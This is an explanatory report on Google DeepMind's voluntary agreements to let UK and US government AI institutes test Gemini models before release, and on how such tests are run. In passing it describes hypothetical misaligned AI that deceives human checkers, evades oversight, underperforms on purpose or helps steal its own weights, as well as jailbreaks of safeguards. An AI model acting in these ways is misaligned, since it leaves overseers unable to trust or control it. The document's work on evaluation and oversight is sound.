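# Google DeepMind's support for pre-deployment testing by government AI institutes

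## Government AI institutes and the case for testing models before release

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. It builds the Gemini family of models, which Google offers in its own apps and sells to businesses and programmers. Since November 2023, the laboratory has let government bodies test its most capable models, in some cases before public release. The two bodies most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

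Google takes part voluntarily. Its researchers have also written at length that advanced AI could do severe harm, either because people misuse it or because it pursues goals nobody intended. Observers can see the testing as Google acting on that concern, or as a gesture that is easy for a very large company to make.

### Models, safeguards and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Google DeepMind uses the term for its most powerful "foundation models", which are large models that developers train on very broad data and adapt to many tasks. These models answer questions, write software, and increasingly work as agents that carry out long sequences of steps with little human direction.

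In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it to the public. If the developer expands access gradually, some outsiders may already be using the model while that testing continues. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it first gave the model to a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, the company was then taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access "while we gradually expand access".

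Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, lists safeguards such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, checking who users are and paying people who report flaws. A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets past the refusals.

A tester can therefore measure both what the model is able to do and how hard it is to get the model to do it for the wrong person. To measure ability, testers need a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of the protections off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes how UK AISI tested two OpenAI models this way in late 2026. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in just over five hours. The institute had spent five months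 designing, building and securing that test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the strength of safeguards. It reports that the institute's staff found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, although the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

An AI institute here means a public body whose technical staff test AI models before release and tell the government what they find.

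### Why a government would want to look first

US government researchers crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where the industry largely polices itself. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a fair example of the usual procedure. Google's staff chose the scenarios of harm, set the thresholds, ran a full suite of tests and decided that the model had crossed none of the critical thresholds. Google also brought in outside groups, which used their own methods, but it chose the groups and judged what their findings meant for the release.

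Developers who test their own safeguards can miss problems even when they act in good faith. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, recommends having different people build a safeguard and attack it, because a single team tends to share blind spots. It adds that the attackers could be either a separate internal team or external partners. This reasoning supports independent testing but doesn't show that a government has to do it.

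Private firms can supply some of that independence. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside testers of Google DeepMind's models. But private evaluators work on the developer's terms, and the Associated Press notes that the leading AI companies can limit their access or dispense with their evaluations. A government institute that relies on voluntary access has part of the same weakness, but it also has secret information that the firms mostly lack.

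To judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps hold weapon makers back, and governments classify much of that information. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google based its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. The American institute can consult the departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. It has to rely on them for the classified part, because its own mandate covers unclassified evaluations.

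Governments can also keep their test questions private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the American institute, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely circulated tests, so a good score on a public test may mean little. His point is sound, though Scale sells testing and has an interest in making it.

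All of this would justify testing at any time. The reason to test before release is that a developer cannot undo some of the consequences afterwards, and this argument is strongest for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. By contrast, Google keeps Gemini's weights and runs the model on its own machines, so it can patch, restrict or withdraw the model if a flaw turns up. For Gemini, the argument therefore covers only the damage people could do before a fix and the possibility that someone steals the weights.

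Testing closed models can also give governments time to prepare for open models with similar abilities. Using outside data on models released up to October 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is still similar, a government that tests a new Gemini model learns roughly what anyone will be able to download within a year, and has some months to prepare hospitals, banks and power companies. British ministers have put more emphasis on fixing vulnerabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told UKTN (2025) that the aim was to work with developers to find and fix them before wide use.

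The case has weak points. A test before release measures a model at one moment, but people keep improving the software around it. The AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best such software, which lets a model use tools and break up tasks, raised success on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40 per cent over the model alone. Time for testing is also short. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Argon, two weeks after it made Argon widely available.

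### The two institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its research covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models' ability to work autonomously, loss of human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

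The American institute was created the same month as a result of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. It was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on joint testing. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo described work across "the full spectrum of risks", to national security and to society at large.

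That broad focus narrowed under President Donald Trump. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of AI in the US economy, an international environment friendly to American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

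The latest name followed an executive order of late September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though the legal definition is unchanged for now. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives the current mandate. CAISSI is to be industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to examine foreign systems for back doors and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

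Neither institute licenses models, and developers do not need approval from either to release one. Both institutes have been renamed, but their legal role has been advisory from the start. The difference in their remits matters more for Google DeepMind. The British institute's list of subjects includes loss of human control, which CAISI's mandate does not mention.

### What Google DeepMind says it fears

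In April 2025, Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's thinking on severe harm, which they define as incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. They consider it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, and they sort the dangers into four areas by cause.

- Misuse: a person deliberately instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure.
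- Misalignment: the system itself knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Their example is a model that gives confident answers which survive human checking although the model "knows" them to be wrong. They use "know" very broadly, so the category takes in more than deliberate deceit.
- Mistakes: the system does harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.
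- Structural risks: harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no change to a single one of them would have prevented it.

The areas overlap. A misaligned system could, for instance, recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. The paper covers only misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should deal with most mistakes and that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. The company's own researchers also call technical work only half of the picture and want common standards so that competition does not drive safety down, which is an argument for bodies outside the company.

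Google acts on these worries through its Frontier Safety Framework. The company published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, lists twelve developers with policies of this kind in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The framework centres on critical capability levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. To set them, Google's staff identify the main ways a model might lead to such harm and determine the minimum set of abilities it would need. They have defined CCLs for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, large-scale manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Because a model might reach a CCL between assessments, they also set a lower alert threshold as an early warning.

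In cyber tests that Google reported in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. When a model reaches a CCL, staff must strengthen its safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. An internal governance body then decides whether the release can go ahead.

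Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model reaches the one for misalignment when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

The levels are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores fits them. The cyberattack level refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no benchmark measures directly. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In doubtful cases, it can record that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the company's summary for Argon gives this verdict for several thresholds. A second opinion would be most useful in such cases. Under the framework, Google "may engage" governments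 where appropriate, but is not required to.

### Commitment or gesture

A costly signal is an action that shows commitment because a party without the commitment would lose too much by copying it. Paying for a safety feature that delays a product is a costly signal, while issuing a press release is not. Government testing could be either, depending on its terms. Five questions help to determine which it is.

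1. Is the company bound? A promise that Google can drop without penalty is weaker evidence than one it would have to break in public or in court.
2. Is access early and deep? Testers who receive a finished product a few days before launch, with all its safeguards on, can find out little about what the model is able to do. Isaac and Larter write that UK AISI has tested Google DeepMind's "most capable models" since 2023, a phrase that leaves open when, and in what form, the institute received them.
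3. Do the tests reach the risks the company says it fears? Google DeepMind names misalignment alongside misuse. A programme confined to weapons and hacking would leave half of the stated concern untouched.
4. Can a result change a release? If no finding could delay a model, restrict it or alter its safeguards, the testing may still inform a government, but it does not protect the public from that model.
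5. Would an unconcerned company have done the same? Testing brings Google free expertise and good relations with two governments. A firm that cared only about those benefits might sign up too, so the telling evidence is whatever Google has given up or accepted beyond what they would justify.

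## What Google DeepMind has agreed to

No published commitment legally requires Google DeepMind to give either institute a Gemini model before release. The company joined statements on testing at two international summits, signed two memoranda in Britain and made an agreement with the American institute. The summit texts and one of the British memoranda are public. The parties announced the other memorandum and the American agreement but did not publish them, so outsiders know only what the parties chose to highlight.

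The exact wording matters because politicians and reporters have often described these undertakings in firmer language than the texts contain.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first reported promise of access predates UK AISI. DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in a June 2023 speech that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models. This is a politician's account of the promise, and "early or priority" could mean access before release or only priority over others afterwards.

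The AI Safety Summit produced a more formal document, *Safety Testing* (2023), which the British government published on 2 November 2023. It is a chair's statement, the host's record of a session on testing, and participants did not sign it. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, with Google and Google DeepMind as separate entries. These participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society.

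They also acknowledged that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Developers were to devise and run safety tests, and governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outside evaluations happen for models developed "within their countries", which in Google's case could mean the UK or the US. Governments also planned to share results with other countries where it was safe. No company agreed to hand over a model, and the statement sets no terms of access.

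The British government described the outcome more strongly in its press release, saying that participants had "agreed" that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs. It presented this as a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, goes further and states that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the summit to give UK AISI pre-release access to their latest models. The companies may have said so in private, but the chair's statement contains no such commitment.

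The statement did little to bind companies in the months that followed. The AI Safety Newsletter, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with UK AISI before deployment. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its most powerful model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

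Google DeepMind was the only company at the session that had given the institute access before deployment. This is good early evidence of its support for testing, because its rivals did less and faced no obvious consequences. However, its headquarters are in London, which probably made cooperation easier and a refusal more awkward.

### Seoul, May 2024

Google's next undertaking, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more detailed. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Google, had agreed to it. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

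The full text is also in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. The companies describe the commitments as voluntary. They agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework in the same month as the Seoul summit. The companies also affirmed their commitment to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

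Four of the eight numbered paragraphs give governments a possible role:

- Paragraph I: when companies assess risk, they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies that those governments consider suitable.
- Paragraph II: they should set thresholds for intolerable risk with input from trusted actors, including home governments, again as appropriate.
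- Paragraph VII: they should share detailed information that they cannot publish with trusted actors, including home governments.
- Paragraph VIII: they will explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models.

These commitments do not require a company to let a government test its models. "As appropriate" leaves the decision to the company, and a company could satisfy paragraph VIII by announcing that no government had been involved. The signatories also define an organisation's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. The signatory is Google, so its home government is the US government. The commitments therefore give UK AISI no particular right to test Gemini, although Google was publicly working with that institute at the time.

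Under Paragraph IV, companies commit, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This is Google's only published commitment on testing under which a bad finding is supposed to stop a release. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results, despite promising in Seoul to disclose such information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had gone through "pre-release testing".

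In the dispute, a journalist could quote the commitments and the company felt it had to answer, but no regulator or court could enforce them. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, similarly noted that no rulebook requires developers to share their models for evaluation.

### The British government's memorandum, December 2025

The UK government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) on 11 December 2025, two years after Bletchley. It mentions UK AISI by name. The parties are the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, whose department contains UK AISI, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Liz Kendall signed for the government, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, signed for the company. Because Google LLC is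 the party, ministers can raise the memorandum with the American company that sells Gemini as well as with the laboratory in London.

The parties call the document an outline of their "shared intent". They deal with public services first, then science, and security last.

Under the section on public services, Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help to government departments. It will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with Google Cloud. It will also try to develop a version of Gemini that is based on England's national curriculum and meets the government's expectations for safety in education, and it will support research into how AI affects teaching and learning.

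The science section covers automated laboratories and datasets for fields such as fusion energy. British researchers are to receive "priority access" to the company's scientific tools, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms.

Under the security section, Google DeepMind will exchange more technical information with UK AISI, including on economic effects, emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating. The two will also do joint research, with Google DeepMind "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". The company will also work with the government on using AI to find and fix threats to the country's computer systems.

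Those few words about priority technical access are all that the memorandum contains on the subject. They leave out most of what a tester would want settled:

- When access begins. The memorandum does not mention release or deployment, so Google could give UK AISI a model on launch day and still keep its word.
- Who the institute has priority over. It could be the public, business customers or other outside testers.
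- Which version it receives. The parties do not mention reduced-safeguard models.
- What the access is for. The promise sits in a sentence about joint research, and the word "testing" does not appear in the document.

In the science section, "priority" seems to mean that British scientists get new tools before other users, which is unrelated to checking a model before release. If the word means the same in the security section, the security promise is weaker than pre-deployment testing.

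The wording can also be read more generously. UK AISI had already been testing the company's models for two years, so the parties may have seen no need to write down a working routine. Loose wording also lets Google give more than a fixed minimum. And the security promises are firmer than those on public services. Google DeepMind "will deepen" its work with the institute, but only "may offer" engineers to departments. Still, if Google DeepMind had wanted to guarantee access before release, it could have done so by adding three or four words.

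Under its general terms, the document lasts 36 months from the last signature, so it should run until about December 2028. The parties state that it is voluntary and not legally binding, that it creates no financial commitments, and that it will neither help nor harm Google in competition for government contracts. They set up no procedure for reviewing whether either side has kept its word, and they do not say who may publish test results or what Google should do if the institute finds something dangerous.

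Under one clause, the memorandum does not affect "any existing or future binding agreements". This allows for a separate contract on testing, such as one that protects Google's trade secrets. If such a contract exists, it may contain some of the missing details.

### The research memorandum with UK AISI

On the same day, Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced a second memorandum, this one directly between the company and the institute. Isaac and Larter, writing for Google DeepMind, say it widens the partnership from testing to more basic research, on subjects such as monitoring how models reason and AI's effects on the economy. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* calls the memorandum an important part of the department's broader partnership with the company.

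Neither announcement includes the memorandum's text, so the public can't check how long it lasts, whether it has any legal force or what it allows the institute to publish. The announcements also differ on what will be shared. Isaac and Larter write that the partners will share access to "proprietary models, data and ideas", while the institute mentions only "data and ideas". This may be loose drafting, but the public can't tell without the text whether Google promised models for the research. Both sides expect joint publications, but no one has promised as much for test results.

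Both announcements treat testing as already under way, but neither side has published the terms. The only public evidence of what Google must do for UK AISI before a launch is the sentence about priority access and the company's past conduct.

### The American agreement, May 2026

The American agreement is clearer about timing. On 5 May 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI will conduct "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". Its agreements with developers "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", and assessment afterwards.

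"Enable" is weaker than "require", so Google may have agreed to make early tests possible without agreeing to submit every model. NIST does not specify which models qualify or how many days testers get. News reports were less careful. Rozen (2026) wrote for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the companies "would hand over new AI models" before deploying them.

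In the announcement, NIST states that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This describes general practice and does not show that Google has promised to do so. NIST also says the agreements "support" testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* goes further and says the models will be tested there. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

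NIST lists the purposes as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. If CAISI finds a flaw in Gemini, Google will learn about it and decide what to change. The announcement mentions no obligation for Google to fix the flaw or delay the release, or for either side to tell the public.

NIST did not attach the agreement. On 11 May, six days after the announcement, Rozen found that the Commerce Department's page about it was gone. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* found no public statement from Google either, but noted that removing a page does not necessarily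 cancel a programme.

Later events support that caution, since Google was taking part in a voluntary US process for pre-release access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon in September. But the institute that made the agreement with it has been unstable. Chris Fall, the director who announced the agreements, had replaced a director who was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Fall had resigned after a few months and that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing.

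### Twenty months after OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the American institute on 29 August 2024, just over 20 months before Google's agreement. The institute announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that it would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

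On paper, the timing of access is much the same as in Google's agreement, but the aims differ more. In 2024 the institute wanted to study safety risks across a range of areas and ways to reduce them. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies about possible safety improvements. In 2026 NIST wrote mainly about national security and did not mention the British institute.

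Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other two companies may now all have similar terms, but none of the announcements includes the documents that would confirm this. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs". NIST said that the institute had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

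Reporters disagreed about whether Google had an earlier agreement with the US government. NIST wrote that the 2026 agreements "build on previously announced partnerships". Nextgov/FCW took this to mean that Google, Microsoft and xAI had renegotiated earlier voluntary agreements. MeriTalk, in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, took the phrase to refer to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's reading fits better, because NIST calls Google's agreement new and the 2024 announcement covered only OpenAI and Anthropic.

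The American institute, CAISI, may have tested Gemini informally before then. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but NIST did not name the developers. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, provides some evidence against informal testing of Gemini. OpenAI had named both CAISI and UK AISI among the testers of its GPT-5 model, while Google said that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them. CAISI could have been among them, but the Future of Life Institute describes them as civil society and commercial organisations that Google paid for their time, which does not sound like a government body.

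NIST gave no reason for the delay, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances. Google already had a working relationship with UK AISI and may have felt little need for a second one, though this cannot fully explain the delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic came to work with both institutes. The change of government in Washington may also have contributed. According to Axios, observers expected the institute to shift from AI safety to accelerating AI after Donald Trump took office, which would have given a company that had not yet signed little reason to hurry.

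The timing in 2026 suggests that government pressure had more to do with it. Google, Microsoft and xAI all reached agreements on the same day, as officials grew more worried about powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos. One day earlier, The New York Times had reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release. The companies must have started negotiating before that report appeared, but they may well have already known that an order was possible. If so, Google's agreement is weak evidence of concern about safety, since a company without that concern would also have preferred voluntary tests to compulsory ones.

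In early 2024, Google was giving UK AISI models before deployment with no published agreement, while rivals that had joined the same summit statement as Google were not. Whether a company has signed an agreement therefore does not show whether it gave testers access, or gave it in time.

### The undertakings side by side

Google's latest commitment moves away from government testing. On 29 September 2026, it joined other leading AI companies in a White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, the companies agreed to strengthen safety monitoring during training and to bring in external auditors. Each company may choose its own evaluators and decide whether to publish their findings. The accord is non-binding, sets no penalties and does not establish government oversight.

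The table covers Google's undertakings only. "None stated" means that the published text or announcement contains no such duty.

| Undertaking | Date | Binding? | Timing of access | Duty to publish | Duty to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | No; a chair's statement | Supports tests before and after deployment; no promise of access | None stated | None stated |
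| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | No; voluntary | No promise of access for governments | Voluntary: a safety framework, and an account of how governments are involved, if at all | Voluntary: no deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds |
| Memorandum with the British government | 11 December 2025 | No; the text rules it out | "Priority" access, with no date relative to release | None stated | None stated |
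| Research memorandum with UK AISI | 11 December 2025 | Unknown; text not published | Unknown | Joint publications planned; exact terms unknown | Unknown |
| Agreement with CAISI | 5 May 2026 | Described as voluntary; text not published | Before and after release | None stated | None stated; product improvements are voluntary |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No | No government access; private auditors | None; each company decides | None stated; no penalties |

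## How a government test of a model is run

None of Google's published commitments describes an actual test. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as it was then called, and its British counterpart described their joint test of o1, a model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. They recorded what they received, what they ran and what they had no time for, and a test of a Gemini model has to go through much the same stages. The scores are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have long since overtaken o1.

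### What the developer hands over

The first choice in a test is which version of the model the testers get, and the developer mostly makes it. Developers keep adjusting a model until close to its launch, so outsiders may test a different version from the one the public later uses. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received an early version of o1 without the full set of safeguards that OpenAI planned for the release. This version also made mistakes when it called software tools and formatted its output. The testers built workarounds and warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many tests.

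The missing safeguards did not make it harder to measure what o1 could do, but a full test also needs the version with safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an experiment.

GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. The researchers then reworded the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. The two models would have seemed equally dangerous on a test of knowledge alone. The researchers had no access to versions of the models with reduced safeguards, so they had to measure knowledge with questions mild enough to get past the filters. They want government institutes to have that access.

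The developer also decides how testers reach the model. The simplest arrangement is a programming interface, through which testers send questions to the developer's machines and get answers back. This is quick, and the developer keeps possession of the model, but its machines receive the questions in plain text.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers learn more if they can read it. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the knowledge, misread the task or deliberately underperformed, but the written reasoning sometimes shows which of these happened. A developer can give testers the full reasoning, give them a summary or withhold it.

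Testers can do more with a copy of the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists techniques that require them, such as probing the activity inside a model while it works, or steering that activity to see how the answers change. Usually only evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its employees, get a copy, because the weights represent a huge investment and could do harm in the wrong hands.

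### Getting the best out of the model

Testers then have to make the model perform as well as it can, since a determined attacker would do the same. This process, called elicitation, takes time. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the length of the institutes' access to o1 only as a "limited period".

During that period, the testers first ran trial versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for failures that had more to do with the test set-up than with the model. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment and ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks to reduce them, then ran the full set again. Their report is based on this second full run.

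In many of the tests, o1 worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. This continued until o1 solved the task or reached the step limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests.

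Each model had ten attempts at every task in those tests. The main score, which the testers call pass@10, is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once. This is a sensible measure for hacking because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't.

### What the institutes tested, and what they found

The two institutes ran separate tests of o1 in cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development. They compared it with four models that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison matters because a dangerous ability adds less risk if a public model already has it.

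| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks for an apprentice | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving nine machine-learning systems (100% = best human result) | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

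One summary in the technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 per cent, but its results section and NIST's overview both have 36.

In most tests o1 did about as well as models already on the market, or slightly worse. The exception was the American hacking test, where it solved every challenge that any other model had solved, and three more in cryptography. It beat the best single competitor by four challenges out of 40, a thin lead given that the testers put the standard error of each score at about eight percentage points.

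The testers also needed measures of human skill to compare the models against. For the American challenges, they used the time the first successful team took in the original hacking competitions. Experts graded each of UK AISI's 47 tasks by the skill it required, with an apprentice defined as someone with one to three years of professional experience. Thirty-two of these tasks were written privately so that they were less likely to appear in a model's training data. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read records of the models' attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

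For biology, US AISI used 1,166 questions from a public benchmark whose makers had also tested PhD-level experts. o1 seemed weaker than the experts in four of the five categories and about equal to them at reading tables. But the result depended on how much the testers spent. In a category on cloning, which means copying and joining pieces of DNA, o1 fell short of the experts with one answer per question but matched them when the testers used its most frequent answer out of 20. The testers did not repeat this in the largest category, on DNA and protein sequences, because it would have cost too much for 600 questions. If they had, o1 might have looked more capable there too.

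US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged limits in their testing of o1. They spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so they may have understated what o1 could do for a user with a larger budget. UK AISI tried only one type of agent. Most of its hacking tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, only two required an expert, and none matched the skills of a state's hackers. It ran no automated tests of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access. It concluded that it could not assess the "ceiling of capabilities" for o1. US AISI remained uncertain what the biology scores meant for real-world risk.

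### Who learns the result

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1. The public did not see the results until 18 December, 13 days after the release, so people who used the model before then could not consider them first. The published biology findings were incomplete because UK AISI decided not to publish its own.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, mentions that both institutes had tested a version of it but leaves out their results. Those results are public only because the governments published them separately.

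The institutes did not judge whether o1 was safe or fit for release, and they wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that it was. A company that cites a government test as reassurance is therefore claiming more than these institutes did.

Since then, detailed reports on single models have not become routine. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from two years of testing, and the institute explained that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers. The institute also keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse. There are good reasons for this secrecy, and a developer that shares a model early may insist on some of it, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well or its poor results were kept private.

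### How UK AISI's methods have changed

UK AISI has filled several of the gaps it named in 2024. It published the first headline results of its tests in May 2024, from an exercise on models that were already public. At about the same time, it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. US AISI ran its tests of o1 on Inspect. Sharing a tool lets the two institutes build on each other's work without writing everything twice.

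The hacking tasks have become much harder. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete many steps on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through such a network within hours in late 2026, so making the tests harder only helps temporarily.

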